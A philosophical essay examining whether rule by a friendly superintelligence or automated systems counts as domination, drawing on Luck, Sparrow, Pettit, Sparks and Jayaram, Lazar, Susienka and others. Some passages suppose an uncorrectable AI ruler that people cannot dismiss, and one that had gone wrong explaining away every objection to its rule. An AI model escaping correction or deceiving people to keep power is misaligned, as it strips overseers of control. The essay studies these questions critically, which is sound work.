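Luck takes his everyday example of acceptable domination, the family, from the philosopher Anca Gheaus. In *Child-rearing with Minimal Domination* (2021), Gheaus argues that parents should be able to dominate their children. Removing the domination would mean making it impossible for parents to use power with impunity in ways that do not serve the child's interests, which would presumably require watching families very closely. Gheaus thinks this would sacrifice things that matter more than republican freedom, including good care and the intimacy in which parents and children both have an interest. But she also thinks parents should raise children under the least dominating arrangement available.

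Luck notes that children are vulnerable in ways adults are not, because their mental abilities are still developing. A kind of domination that is permissible or even required for children may therefore be wrong for adults. He acknowledges that someone could argue that humans are as immature beside a superintelligence as children are beside their parents, but says he is not making that argument. He takes from Gheaus only the point that domination is sometimes permissible.

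Sparrow can accept this modest point. The details of Gheaus's argument make Luck's ruler harder to defend. Parents lose most of their power when a child grows up, and neighbours, teachers and courts can intervene in the meantime. Gheaus accepts the remaining domination because children could not have a close family life without it. Nobody has shown that adults need anything comparable from a machine they cannot remove. Gheaus also requires us to choose the least dominating arrangement. If a machine with narrow powers could prevent atrocities, anyone who follows her should prefer it to one with power over everything.

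### Must the power cover everything?

In the example of the three mountain towns, suppose the people in the valley with the friendly AI plan to open a dam and drown a village downstream. It would be much better if the AI could stop them, but for that it needs to control only the dam's gates, not the road, the lights or who may build on the east bank. Human societies usually deal with the same problem by giving police and courts limited powers and making them answer to the public. Luck suggests that if uncontrollable interference were the only way to stop a terrorist organisation or a rogue nation from committing an atrocity, that group should arguably be dominated. It would not follow that everybody else should be.

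This reply doesn't apply to his science-fiction example, because there the whole of humanity has become the rogue group. No human court could stop the attack, since the judges would support it. An AI that only refused to help might not stop it either, because people would already have the technology. Something outside human control would then need at least the power to block the attack. But these conditions are extreme, and even they would justify only power over weapons and perhaps over the means of making them.

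Republicans could also agree, without valuing freedom any less, that the AI should step in. When Luck's AI can't oppose human interests, humans hold unchecked power over every other civilisation, which is also domination. Someone who cares about freedom for aliens as well as for humans already has a reason to want the attack stopped. The example is a good objection to building an AI that serves humanity whatever humanity wants, but it is much weaker support for a ruler with power over everyone's daily life.

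### Who judges the ruler?

Luck says the real question is whether a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to dominate people, and he is not particularly confident that it would be. Swinburne can derive God's goodness from the other attributes he ascribes to God. Nobody can derive an AI's goodness from its intelligence alone if Bostrom is right in *Superintelligence* (2014) that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. Somebody therefore has to examine the machine and decide whether it is good.

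Kant thought people could not escape this task even in religion. He wrote in the *Groundwork* that they must compare even the Holy One of the Gospels with their own ideal of moral perfection before they can recognise him as good. Gregory Kaebnick, research director at the Hastings Center for Bioethics, takes a similar lesson from a papal encyclical on AI. He argues that blind acceptance is dangerous and that people need to understand what they are accepting. Koutsakis and Giannakaki likewise think Luck's proposal is worst when people do not understand how the AI works.

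The builders might test the machine thoroughly before it gained power. Later generations would be fortunate if the builders judged it correctly, but nobody could correct a mistake. If people instead kept judging the machine and retained the right to dismiss it, they would control it and would no longer need Luck's defence of domination. Asking the machine whether it was a good ruler would not help, because an intelligent bad ruler would give the same answer as a good one.

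Luck's story makes this problem worse, because his AI proves its worth just when people have become too corrupt to recognise it. To the people whose attack it blocks, an AI acting for the right reasons would look just like one that had turned against them. Conversely, an AI that had gone wrong could explain away every objection to its rule as a sign of human decadence, and people would have no independent way to show that it was mistaken. Even if optimal freedom correctly describes what a perfectly good ruler would allow, people deciding whether to accept a particular ruler could not use it to find out whether that ruler was perfectly good.

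### Do thoughts of God make people trust AI?

Luck also cites psychological research as a reason for comparing AI with God. *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making* (Karataş and Cutright, 2023) reports a positive association between thinking about God and accepting AI, which Luck hopes will count against Sparrow's worry. The researchers ran eight preregistered experiments with 2,462 participants in total. Some participants wrote about what God meant to them, while people in a dental clinic's waiting room heard either music that evoked God or secular music. The researchers then compared how willing people were to consider recommendations from AI and from humans on matters such as films, food, mutual funds and dental procedures.

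People who had been thinking about God relied less on human recommendations and were more willing to consider those from AI. Karataş and Cutright suggest that thinking about God makes people feel small, and that people who feel small are more likely to notice that humans make mistakes. They also tested whether AI benefits from seeming as mysterious as God, and found no support for this. Data on the use of automated financial advisers by 53,563 people in 21 countries were consistent with the experiments. In an article from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, *Research Suggests Thinking About God Makes People More Likely to Trust AI Recommendations*, Cutright says that the effect weakens people's preference for humans to something nearer 50/50 but does not reverse it.

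*Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?* (Moore, Schroeder and colleagues, 2024) repeated the five online experiments, keeping closely to the original procedures, and found no effect statistically different from zero in any of them. FORRT, an open-research organisation that keeps an atlas of replications, lists the attempt as failed and gives correlations of between 0.00 and 0.03 for four of the experiments. A correlation of 0.03 means that thinking about God explained less than a tenth of one per cent of the variation in people's answers. Moore and colleagues did not repeat the other three experiments and could not say why the results differed. In their *Reply to Moore et al.* (2024), Karataş and Cutright point to how well participants followed the instructions and what they already thought of AI as possible reasons.

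Earlier work on reminders of God makes the failure less surprising. In 2015, Kupor, Laurin and Levav reported, based on nine studies, that such reminders make people take more risks. *Do Religious Primes Increase Risk Taking?* describes two replications with 1,104 participants, neither of which reproduced the effect.

Recent studies disagree on the separate question of whether religious people are generally friendlier to AI. Zheng (2026), in *In God We Trust In AI We Ask*, connects religion with openness to moral advice from AI and suggests that humility and openness to wisdom may be part of the reason. *God or the machine* (2026) links stronger religiosity with negative attitudes to AI. One of its two studies, a survey of 411 religious Americans, examined whether an aversion to "playing God" might explain the link.

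Luck's philosophical argument does not depend on these findings, since what makes people like a ruler's recommendations does not settle whether they should accept its rule. The experiments are also a poor guide to how people would feel about being ruled, because participants were considering advice, which people can reject, for example by watching a different film from the one an AI chose.

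## The case that a thing without a will cannot dominate

Sparrow and Luck disagree about whether people should accept a superintelligent master, but both mostly assume that a machine could be one. Some philosophers would deny this because they think only someone with a will can be a master. On their view, a machine without a will can no more dominate people than a mountain can. The idea behind this view is much older than computers.

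### Two kinds of dependence

In *Emile* (1762), a book about the upbringing of an imaginary boy, Jean-Jacques Rousseau distinguished dependence on things, which comes from nature, from dependence on people, which comes from society. He thought dependence on things does not harm liberty or breed vices, whereas dependence on people breeds every kind of vice and corrupts the master along with the slave. The boy's tutor should therefore let him run into physical obstacles and never give him an order. Rousseau wrote that children accept that something they want is all gone, unless they suspect a lie. He also wrote that they will happily play in the snow until they are blue, but if an adult forced them to come in, they would feel the constraint a hundred times more than the cold.

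Rousseau hoped that politics could work in the same way. If no human power could break a nation's laws, just as nobody can break the laws of nature, dependence on people would become dependence on things. Citizens would have the benefits of society without being at one another's mercy. He meant laws backed by the will of the whole people, but a government run by incorruptible machinery might come closer to his description than any government he knew.

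In Rousseau's method of education, the boy meets only obstacles, but the tutor has chosen many of them. Rousseau advises the tutor to stop the boy from doing what he should not, without forbidding it or explaining why, and to make every refusal as firm as a wall of brass. The boy may believe the nature of things is stopping him when it is really a man who has planned his day. On Pettit's account, a person need not notice domination to suffer it, so the boy is probably less free than he feels. People living under a machine could be in the same position if somebody else had decided what the machine would prevent.

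In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin (1958) quotes Rousseau's remark that "the nature of things does not madden us, only ill will does". Rousseau was describing what makes people angry, but Berlin uses the remark to help explain coercion. A man who cannot jump ten feet, or who cannot read because he is blind, is not coerced, because coercion requires other human beings to interfere deliberately. Berlin's harder example is a man too poor to buy bread. If his poverty is like a disease, it is a misfortune but not a loss of freedom. He is unfree if other people have arranged things so that he, unlike others, cannot get enough money. Two observers could therefore agree about how poor he is but disagree about whether he is unfree, because they explain his poverty differently.

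Berlin does not require ill will, nor does he consistently require a deliberate act. Shortly after defining coercion, he says that oppression depends on the part other human beings play in frustrating someone's wishes, directly or indirectly, with or without intending to. This makes it hard for people to shift responsibility onto a machine. If a benefits computer wrongly cuts off a family's money, the officials who installed it have played an indirect part, even if none of them has heard of the family. Berlin also writes throughout of interference by *human beings*, which taken literally would mean that an alien tyrant could not take away anyone's political liberty. He was presumably contrasting people with natural obstacles and had no reason to consider other intelligent beings, so his wording does not settle how his view applies to a superintelligence.

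Kant offers a reason why another person's will should matter even when its effects are no worse than the weather's. In *The Science of Right*, he defines freedom as independence from the compulsory will of another, and calls this the only right that people have from birth. For Kant, everyone ought to be his own master, and others may bind him only to what he could bind them to in return. A landslide can trap a traveller for a month, but she remains her own master because it does not put her under anyone's direction. Unlike Rousseau in his remark about ill will, Kant does not consider benevolence or unkindness when he asks what is right between people. A kind master who directs the traveller's life for her own good takes away her independence just as a cruel one does.

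*The Science of Right* leaves some room for dispute about how far this goes. *Two Conceptions of Freedom in Kant's Political Philosophy* (2025) points out that external freedom can mean either the independence people have by birth or freedom in the outward use of their choices. The argument about machines relies on freedom as independence. A jammed gate might well hamper someone's outward use of her choices, whether or not anybody meant to jam it, but because the gate has no will, it cannot make her dependent on its will.

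### Replacing the official

Many people already deal with machines where they would once have dealt with an official. Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, argue that this can make them freer. They use "rule by automation" to mean any automated process that replaces human discretion in administering the law, enforcing it or judging cases under it, from a camera that fines drivers for running a red light to a machine-learning system that looks for tax fraud. They do not propose that machines write the laws.

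The argument starts from the republican case for the rule of law, that laws control the wills of the people in charge. But somebody has to decide which law fits a case, what it means and what it requires, and an official with discretion over these questions has some power over the person whose case it is. Pettit thinks this discretion is harmless if people can contest the decision and punish abuses, and if they have good grounds, by local standards, for trusting the official. Citizens must also have an equal influence over the laws that constrain the official, and those laws must rest on reasons that everyone can accept. In his view, anyone who gets a bad result under these conditions has merely had "tough luck".

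Sparks and Jayaram doubt this because of police searches. Suppose that citizens with equal influence adopt a rule allowing officers to search anyone of whom they have a reasonable suspicion. Everyone accepts the reasons for the rule, the police are trustworthy by local standards, and people can complain afterwards. But "reasonable suspicion" is vague, so whoever hears the complaint will often defer to the officer's judgement. A man walking home is still subject to the officer's decision, even if the officer means well. Sparks and Jayaram suspect that anyone who has gone through such a search will agree. Discretion may allow experts to make better decisions, but they answer that it does not reduce an official's power over the people affected. They quote Justice Douglas, who dissented when the US Supreme Court gave police more freedom to stop and search people. He called the decision "a long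 step down the totalitarian path", though he granted that the step was perhaps desirable for dealing with lawlessness.

Pettit could reply that the complaints procedure is at fault in this example. If courts examined each search closely instead of deferring to the police, the officer would have much less freedom to act as he pleased. That seems right, so the example is a stronger objection to the practice of most police forces than to Pettit's theory. But Sparks and Jayaram also argue that Pettit's conditions are hard to meet, especially the one about trust, and the reply doesn't answer this. Pettit could also say that some discretion is inevitable, and that without officials citizens would dominate one another. But if machines can do the officer's work, his discretion is not inevitable.

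They illustrate the alternative with a bank loan. A computer system compares the applicant's details with a standard of creditworthiness and approves or refuses the loan without anyone making a decision about her. A similar system could find the relevant law, check whether it covers a case and give a ruling. Sparks and Jayaram think such a system reduces domination partly because it has no will or intentions, and on Pettit's definition only an agent can dominate. It also has no discretion, so it treats like cases alike and people can plan around the rules. The system meets the eyeball test because nobody's fate depends on its mood or on showing it enough respect.

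The claim that people need not show the machine respect is too general. It holds for a system that looks only at income and debts, but a designer could build one that gives better treatment to people who write politely, and applicants would soon learn to flatter it. Whether people have to be deferential depends on what the system rewards, and a system without a will could reward deference. The claim about discretion also fits some machines better than others. Anyone can read the rule that a traffic camera applies, but a system trained on millions of past cases may be perfectly consistent while people remain unable to predict what it will do. Sparks and Jayaram allow for this when they say that people could anticipate the results only if the system were transparent enough.

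In a hypothetical city, 200 police officers each decide whom to search. The city replaces their judgement with a system that scores every situation from 0 to 100 and permits a search at 70 or above. Pedestrians really do gain from this, because they no longer depend on the temper or prejudices of whichever officer they meet, and nobody can single one of them out for a search out of personal dislike. But somebody chose the threshold of 70, and if one administrator can lower it to 50 without consulting anyone, he has a power over every pedestrian in the city that none of the 200 officers had.

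### The people behind the machine

The administrator in this example might seem to defeat the argument, because if a machine does what its builders or owners want, people who escape an official's will only become subject to the will of whoever controls the machine. Sparks and Jayaram reply first that general rules are better than decisions about individuals, even when the people who make the rules are unaccountable. They cite Frank Lovett, who argues that once a powerful group governs by public rules, the people under it know where they stand and no longer need to curry favour. Lovett counts this as a reduction in domination, but it does not end domination, and Sparks and Jayaram accept that many republicans would want much more.

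They therefore set three conditions, modeled on Pettit's requirements for law. The people's representatives, or those to whom they delegate authority, should introduce the system. Citizens should be able to contest its decisions before a human authority or another automated system. And the system should give weight only to factors that everyone can accept as relevant. The bank may meet none of these conditions. Citizens do not choose its officials, a customer who is refused a loan may have nowhere to appeal, and the bank may have picked its standard of creditworthiness to suit itself. In that case the program transmits the bankers' interests to each applicant, who is no freer than if a banker had made the decision in person.

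An appeal to a human brings back some of the discretion that automation was supposed to remove. Sparks and Jayaram concede this and suggest it may be a reason to automate appeals too. They add that an automated first decision still helps, because even a decision that someone later reverses has consequences in the meantime. But automating both stages would leave citizens with no influence except over the design of the system, which would make the first of the three conditions very important. In the city with the search scores, for example, it would matter very much whether an elected council had to vote on the number 70 in public.

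Private companies run many of the systems that affect people most, and they rarely meet these conditions. *Digital Domination* treats its criticism of such companies as complementary to the argument in *Rule by Automation*, because the criticism identifies where the conditions fail. In one of its cases, Victor Miller used ChatGPT to create a chatbot candidate for mayor, and OpenAI blocked his access to end the candidacy. In another, Elon Musk's platform X censored some content before an important election because Turkey's leaders demanded it, and Turkish voters had no control over that decision. The companies may have had defensible reasons in either case, but a republican would object that the people affected could not hold them to those reasons.

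These examples support the view that people use machines to dominate others. *Digital Domination* also describes algorithms themselves as able to interfere "with impunity and at will", which is harder to defend. Its example is a man secretly shopping for an engagement ring, who uses a private browser so that ring advertisements on his other devices won't spoil the surprise. The essay compares him with a slave who flatters his master. But people often change their behaviour because of things that have no will, as when they take an umbrella because it might rain. If the man is dominated, it is because a company decided to track its customers and could change its methods whenever it liked, since the advertising program itself exercises no will over him.

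In her dissertation, *Freedom in the Digital Age*, the philosopher Jonne Maas argues that the developers of AI systems in essential sectors such as healthcare dominate the people who use those systems directly or indirectly. In a hospital, these might be the doctor who consults the system and the patient whose treatment depends on it. Maas attributes the developers' power to how decision-making is distributed, the technical limitations of AI systems, and social structures that strengthen developers and weaken users. If she is right, a well-meaning developer cannot solve the problem by building a more accurate product, because two of these sources lie outside the product. She proposes that developers should explicitly design for non-domination and consider regulation and the wider economy when they do so.

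In a shorter paper, *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, Maas (2025) describes the relationship differently. She argues that basic liberties increasingly depend on AI systems that nobody can hold to account, because regulation is ineffective, and she calls this domination between the AI and the person subject to it. Since basic liberties belong to every citizen, she concludes that everyone in a modern digital society suffers domination. Sparks and Jayaram could accept nearly all of this if the dominating party were the developer, or a state that lets the developer do as it likes. Maas's own diagnosis points that way, since she traces the problem to an "innovation-friendly" approach that social and economic structures make possible. People adopt such an approach and could adopt a different one.

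### When is a machine only a tool?

Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, argues that it is becoming less true that every automated system has an owner who is really in charge of it. He uses "power over" to mean the ability to affect someone's life substantially by helping or harming them, changing their options, or shaping what they believe and want. A system that applies rules its programmers wrote may be only a tool, in which case the people subject to it are really subject to those who put it in place. But if a system learns its behaviour, and works too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to control effectively, then perhaps the system itself exercises power.

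Under Lazar's rough test, one party very likely has power over another if it can substantially affect them, can do otherwise, and is not under another agent's effective control. He doesn't require the party to be conscious or morally responsible, and he thinks chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude fairly clearly have power over their users.

Anyone who thinks that domination requires a will can fairly ask Lazar what he means by being able to do otherwise. A chess program can play any legal move, and its programmer may not know which one it will choose, but it is far from obvious that the program could have done otherwise in the sense that a police officer could have let someone pass. If Lazar means only that different inputs would have led to different outputs, a vending machine meets that part of his test. If he means something closer to choosing for reasons, fewer systems pass, and those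 that do start to look as though they have a will. Either way, Lazar has found a real gap in the claim that power must belong either to a machine's owners or to nobody. A company might release a system it can no longer control, and it would be misleading to describe everything the system then did as an exercise of the company's will.

Lazar's argument explains why human control of a system is often not reassuring. He calls these systems force multipliers, because they let fewer people affect more choices in more lives. One example is COMPAS, an American program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. In the past, he writes, no individual could influence bail decisions across many parts of the United States except through the proper legislative and judicial processes. Now the head of the company that makes COMPAS can influence them by preferring one mathematical definition of fairness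 to another. The administrator who sets the search score has the same kind of power within a single city. For a republican, taking discretion from many officials is an improvement only if that discretion does not pass to one unaccountable executive.

Good results do not remove this worry. Lazar asks what power is used for, but also how it is exercised and by whom. His example of the question of who should decide is the smartphone apps that warned people of contact with someone who had COVID-19. The apps could work well on most phones only by using a protocol that Apple and Google had developed. The companies chose a design that protected privacy but could not help health workers trace contacts by hand. Lazar thinks that even if the companies struck the right balance between privacy and health, the public health authorities of democracies should have made that decision. People who used the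 apps were subject to a decision by two companies, even though their phones had no will of their own.

### Domination with nobody in charge

Sparks and Jayaram also consider an objection that would apply even to a machine with no one behind it. Some republicans believe domination does not always need a dominator. If they are right, removing every will from government might leave people no freer.

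This objection comes mainly from Dorothea Gädeke. *Rule by Automation* uses a version of her mugger example, in which the mugger waits in a park in a sexist society. He could overpower any visitor, man or woman. Gädeke says that he does not dominate the men, because society would effectively punish him for attacking them and his strength does not reflect any difference in standing between him and them. The women lack the standing that the men have, whether or not there is a mugger in the park. Gädeke calls this systemic domination, meaning the systematic disempowerment that people suffer beyond their relation to any particular dominator.

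The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an economic version that goes back to the labour movement. A worker without land or tools has to find an employer to eat. Before he finds one, no particular boss has power over him, yet he is not free to avoid having a boss. At that point, the way society is organised seems to limit his freedom. Pettit and Lovett would answer that such arrangements make it easier for some people to dominate others but do not themselves dominate anyone. This answer is consistent with their definitions, but it leaves them without an obvious name for what is wrong with the worker's position before he is hired.

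The difference between social structures and the weather matters most for the argument about machines. The encyclopedia notes that storms and diseases dominate people only in a metaphorical sense, because domination is a complaint against other people. Laws, markets and customs have no will either, but human activity made them and could have made them differently. The same is true of machines. Rousseau's division into things and people has no obvious place for something that people make and that then tells people what to do. So even if a machine has no more will than snow, complaining about the machine may not be as pointless as complaining about snow.

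Sparks and Jayaram accept that, on Gädeke's interpretation, republicans would have no special reason to favour automation, but they argue that people who care about equal standing do have reasons to favour it. Officials can apply an equal law in bad faith, using it to favour their friends or to push people around. A badly designed automated system may interpret a law badly, but it has no ends of its own and so cannot act in bad faith. They also argue that an automated system does not add a new superior. They compare it with inherited laws, which Niko Kolodny has called rule by the "dead hand of the past". People have no ongoing social relations with the dead, so nobody today ranks below the dead legislators whose laws they obey. Sparks and Jayaram think the same is true of automated systems, though whether a person could rank below a more advanced machine is a separate question.

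This reply works only if the law the machine applies is fair. Those who make it mention caste systems, in which the rules assign some people a lower place. An automated caste system would be worse than an ordinary one in at least one way, because a machine would enforce the rules every time, while a clerk who is tired, bribed or ashamed may let someone break them. Taking human wills out of such a society would remove many petty tyrants but leave the basic injustice in place.

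Gädeke's account is harder to apply to a machine that treats everyone alike. Under an ownerless AI that gave everybody the same rights and took orders from nobody, no group of humans would have a lower standing than any other. One could say that this society contains no domination, or that everyone in it is in the position of the women in the park, since nobody's voice would count. Her emphasis on unequal standing supports the first view, but republicans also care whether people have a voice worth hearing, and a society in which everyone equally lacked one would hardly satisfy them.

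### Judging the judge

After defending automation, Sparks and Jayaram admit that it makes them uneasy. They imagine a machine convicting someone of a crime and sending him to prison. Even if the sentence is perfectly just, they expect people to feel that something is wrong. They think most republicans and social egalitarians cannot explain this feeling, because both groups focus more on getting rid of bad relationships than on whether people have good relationships with those in power.

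One proposed explanation is that rulers and ruled can swap roles. Aristotle described democracy as ruling and being ruled in turn, and a ruler who will later be subject to his own decisions has a reason to be moderate. An automated judge will never stand trial, but few human judges expect to either, so this explanation would count against human courts almost as much. The legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson suggest that it is enough if the judge and the accused *might* have been in each other's places. Sparks and Jayaram object that if a society picked its lifelong rulers at random in childhood, anyone could have become a ruler, but nobody would call that society democratic.

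Sparks and Jayaram are most convinced by the kind of swap that happens within a single meeting, where the judge evaluates the accused and the accused can evaluate the judge. Besides complaining that the decision was incorrect, he can blame her for it, resent her, or tell her that she ought to be ashamed, and she can feel the force of this because she is human. They compare a marriage in which the partners have equal influence and give each other acceptable reasons for everything, but neither cares about the other's blame or resentment. Something essential seems to be missing. They are unsure how much of this carries over to politics, since society isn't like a marriage. People can still criticise an automated system and try to have it changed, which may be enough.

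Rousseau would probably not have shared Sparks and Jayaram's unease. He recommended dependence on things because nobody can sensibly resent them, and he expected people to be calmer and freer as a result. Sparks and Jayaram think people may lose something valuable when they have no one to resent. Both could be right about different decisions. Few drivers want a personal relationship with whoever fines them for passing a red light, but a prisoner might reasonably want to have been judged by somebody who knew what a year in prison meant. The wider complaint that people lose dignity when no human decides their case does not depend on the republican theory of domination.

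The concession may weaken Sparks and Jayaram's argument more than they acknowledge. They suggest that people can achieve non-domination by being vulnerable to one another's wills, rather than by avoiding vulnerability altogether. A citizen is exposed to an official's decision, for example, and the official to the citizen's blame. If non-domination *requires* this reciprocity, a machine cannot provide it, and their first argument for automation is in doubt. They say only that reciprocity may be a necessary part of freedom or equality. Pettit's definition does not include it, so a republican who keeps to that definition can still accept the case for the traffic camera and the loan program.

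### Machines that do more than apply rules

All of this concerns systems that apply rules made by people. Sparks and Jayaram say that it makes no sense to blame or resent an automated process, but they add in a footnote that this would be false of a highly advanced AI with something equivalent to a will. They set that case aside as remote from their concerns in 2022.

Some people want automation in order to escape the discretion of officials. They object to a police officer who has some discretion under a democratic law that a court can review. If a superintelligent ruler had a will, their reasoning would count strongly against it. A superintelligence that nobody could overrule would have unlimited discretion in every area of life, more than any human being has ever had.

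If a machine had no will, it could not dominate anyone on Pettit's definition, however powerful it was. People would have to ask who controlled it, as they do with the bank's program. In the imaginary valley where a friendly AI closes the road every winter, nobody owns the machine or can redirect it. Suppose its builders died long ago. They may have wronged the town by imposing the machine on it, but they can no longer interfere with anyone at will. On this view, the woman who grew up there has lived under something much more like the snow than like the autocrat in the first valley. She would not have had a master, though she might still be helpless if the machine went wrong, just as she would be if the harvest failed, and she would have good reason to want a machine that people could repair.

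In the original description of her valley, though, the AI has the same reasons as the human autocrat. It closed the road because it thought winter travel was dangerous, and it kept the east bank empty because it wanted a meadow there. A defender of this position has to treat "thought" and "wanted" as shorthand, like "wants" when people say that a thermostat wants the room to be at twenty degrees. That is easy to accept for a barrier that comes down whenever a sensor detects snow, but much harder for a machine that can weigh the dangers of the pass against the townspeople's wish to travel, listen to their objections, and change its mind.

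## The case that machine rule does more harm to dignity

Suppose a woman in the first valley learns in December that her son has fallen ill on the far side of the pass. She asks the autocrat to open the road, and he refuses because he thinks she would die on the way. In the second valley, another mother asks the AI system for the same thing. It refuses for the same reason and in the same words. Both mothers are equally powerless, but many people will feel that the second has suffered something worse, because she could not put her case to another human being.

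This feeling rests on the thought that even an overbearing human master can do things that a machine may be unable to do. The autocrat can recognise the mother as a person like himself. He has to answer for his decision, at least to her face, and he may feel ashamed of it. He can take pity on her and open the road against his own rules. If the AI system has no mind, it can do none of this. Sparks and Jayaram favour automation partly because a machine has no will that people could be subject to. On the view that machine rule does more harm to dignity, the same lack makes it degrading to live under a machine, even if the machine does not dominate anyone in Pettit's sense.

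### Bearing the weight of a decision

In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), which discusses doctors, judges and citizens, the philosopher Christine Susienka argues that handing grave decisions to AI degrades both the people judged and the people who hand the decision over. Her examples include sending someone to prison for life and refusing to pay for a treatment that would save them. The claim is meant to hold even if the AI always reaches the same verdict as a human expert, so making the software more accurate would not resolve her objection.

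Susienka's argument about the people judged relies on what Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, which people can claim simply because they are human moral agents. For Susienka, a judge shows a defendant this respect by bearing the moral weight of the sentence. She must endorse it as her own judgement about this particular man, knowing what it will do to his life. A clerk who reads out a program's sentence does not do this. Neither does the program, which in Susienka's view has no self-consciousness or emotions and does not share the vulnerability that allows human beings to feel compassion for one another. Susienka worries that nobody takes responsibility for an automated decision even when there is no mistake, while other critics often worry that nobody will be accountable for mistakes.

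One could answer that a court where the same program judged everybody would treat them as equals. She replies that it would treat them all the same without anyone recognising any of them.

An overworked magistrate who gets through forty cases in a morning may not bear much moral weight either. Susienka accepts this, writing that if such decisions leave us cold, so much the worse for us. Much ordinary human justice therefore fails her standard. By that standard, a machine is worse than a conscientious judge, but not obviously worse than a bored one. The bored magistrate still differs from the machine because he owes the defendant his attention, and he might do better next time if the defendant reproached him for withholding it.

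Susienka also objects that AI judges people by statistics about others, and says that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability. The claim about probability is too strong, because a patient who hears that nine in ten people with her tumour recover has learned something useful about her own prospects. Human judges also rely on generalisations. It is more plausible that the patient is entitled to have somebody check whether she is an exception.

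Susienka draws on John Dewey to discuss the people who hand the decision over. Dewey thought that democracies break down when citizens lose their sense of "effective responsibility" for society. Susienka adds the legal scholar Norman Spaulding's point that in a free society, any statement of what the law requires also raises the question of whether to follow it. A judge who has to personally sentence a teenager to thirty years may begin to doubt the law. If a program passes the sentence, nobody has that experience, and a bad law may last longer. This is one of her better arguments because she identifies something that would change.

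The obvious compromise is to have a person approve or overrule each decision, but Susienka doubts that many people would overrule the machine. She quotes Karen Yeung's warning that such supervisors could become "moral crumple zones", blamed for a system they only partly control.

She argues for a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, rather than a complete ban on AI in these decisions, and leaves it to public debate to settle which cases. She also allows that someone who has suffered from biased courts may prefer an AI judge. This matters for the comparison between human and machine masters because a defendant whose judges have always despised people like him has never had the recognition that a machine would supposedly take away.

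### Hegel's master and servant

Susienka assumes that being recognised by another person is worth a great deal. G. W. F. Hegel gives the best-known account of why in *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807). Two self-conscious beings meet, and each wants the other to acknowledge it as free and independent. They fight, risking death to show that they value this more than life. One gives in out of fear and becomes the other's servant.

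The master's victory doesn't satisfy him, because he wanted recognition from an equal and gets it only from someone he treats as little better than a tool. He also comes to depend on the servant's labour. The servant, meanwhile, learns discipline and can see his own mind at work in the things he makes. Hegel's story suggests that recognition satisfies people only when it is mutual.

On this account, even a brutal human master needs recognition from his servant, which only another mind can give. A machine might not want recognition, and a superintelligence would probably not need human labour either. Its subjects would then lack the two things that help Hegel's servant, a master who depends on him and work of his own. People whom a machine kept as pets would not have this route to becoming its equals.

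Hegel's story also explains why human mastery is humiliating. The master wants the servant to submit, and the servant knows that another person has beaten him and enjoys the result. A machine that does not care about recognition gains nothing from the servant's submission. Hegel was describing how self-consciousness develops rather than comparing forms of government, so his story cannot show which master is worse. But it suggests that beings who can recognise people can also humiliate them, and that perhaps only such beings can.

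### Turned away at the border

Philosophers called relational egalitarians think equality depends on how people treat one another as well as on what each of them has. Branford (2026), in *Dehumanising Borders*, illustrates this with two communities that live under separate domes and have identical resources. A passage connects the domes, but only the people of Dome A decide who may use it. Nobody in Dome B is poorer as a result, but the residents of Dome A have claimed a one-sided power over those of Dome B.

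Branford thinks real borders work in much the same way. He cites 2018 figures, according to which German authorities rejected around 22 per cent of African visa applicants, compared with around 2 per cent of North Americans and Australians. He also objects that officials work through a narrow list of questions, leave applicants little room to explain a missing document, and give vague reasons for refusals.

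Branford considers seriously, but rejects, the idea that a machine might be an improvement if human officials already treat applicants so mechanically. An AI system would not get tired, could handle a vast number of applications at once, and could take account of personal details that no official has time to read. But it works from a record of the applicant, often a biased one, and may give no intelligible reasons. Even if engineers could remove the bias, he argues, the system could not treat the applicant as an equal, because it does not understand what a moral claim is. He compares this to taking a complaint to a company and reaching a chatbot, which he suggests is irritating partly because it implies that the problem does not deserve a human being's attention.

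Branford shows that an official could recognise an applicant in a way a machine could not, but his own evidence is that officials often don't, so the comparison favours human officials less than his conclusion suggests. Whether applicants lose anything at the border depends on whether governments would otherwise hire more officials and give them time to listen.

Branford's most original objection is about displacement. Citizens already have an unequal relationship with the migrants their state turns away, and they ought to repair it because it is unequal. If they installed a machine, they could instead claim that the relationship no longer exists and that nobody has grounds to complain about it. Branford compares them with feudal lords who leave decisions about their serfs' lives to the weather, wild animals or a roll of the dice.

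A serf whose lord allocates land by rolling dice still has a lord, because the lord could stop using the dice. But this is an objection to people who hide behind machines, and would not apply to an AI that nobody owned or directed. Branford also accepts that the argument is strongest when a machine takes over the whole process. He does not object in principle to using AI to catch human errors, though he thinks even this can distort how officials see the people in front of them.

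### Killed by a machine

The debate about dignity has gone further over autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention once someone has activated them. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer, raised the issue in 2013 as the United Nations expert on unlawful killings. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, Heyns (2017) asks separately whether machines can choose targets lawfully and whether they should hold power over life and death at all. He thinks machines should not hold that power, even if they come to make fewer mistakes than soldiers.

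Heyns argues that an enemy soldier keeps his dignity even when the law allows others to kill him, but that an autonomous weapon reduces him to an object to be destroyed, with no chance of appealing to his attacker's humanity. At present, the law must permit a killing in war and a human being must also think it warranted. Fully autonomous weapons remove the second requirement. Heyns gives the example of Franz Stigler, a German pilot who came across a badly damaged Allied bomber in December 1943. Shooting it down would have qualified him for a medal, but he escorted it to safety.

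Like Susienka, Heyns thinks delegation also harms those who delegate, since people in whose name a machine kills no longer make the moral choice themselves. He does not object in principle to weapons under what he calls meaningful human control. He admits that banning the rest might lead to more deaths, but points out that human rights law also forbids torture, even where it might save people.

Opponents of autonomous weapons have a tactical reason to appeal to dignity. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* recommends the dignity argument partly because it is less vulnerable to "technological fixes" than complaints about accuracy are, though this is an advantage only if the argument is sound.

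The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher (2016), in *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?*, describes dignity as an open concept that lets fierce opponents "speak with one voice" because they can interpret it differently. Zając (2020), in *No Right To Mercy*, explains that Birnbacher thinks people inflate the concept when they apply it to every immoral act or use it to end a discussion. Saying that an act violates human dignity may then seem to explain why the act is wrong, when it only repeats that it is wrong. Zając concludes that anyone who makes the charge should be able to say who has suffered which wrong, and how.

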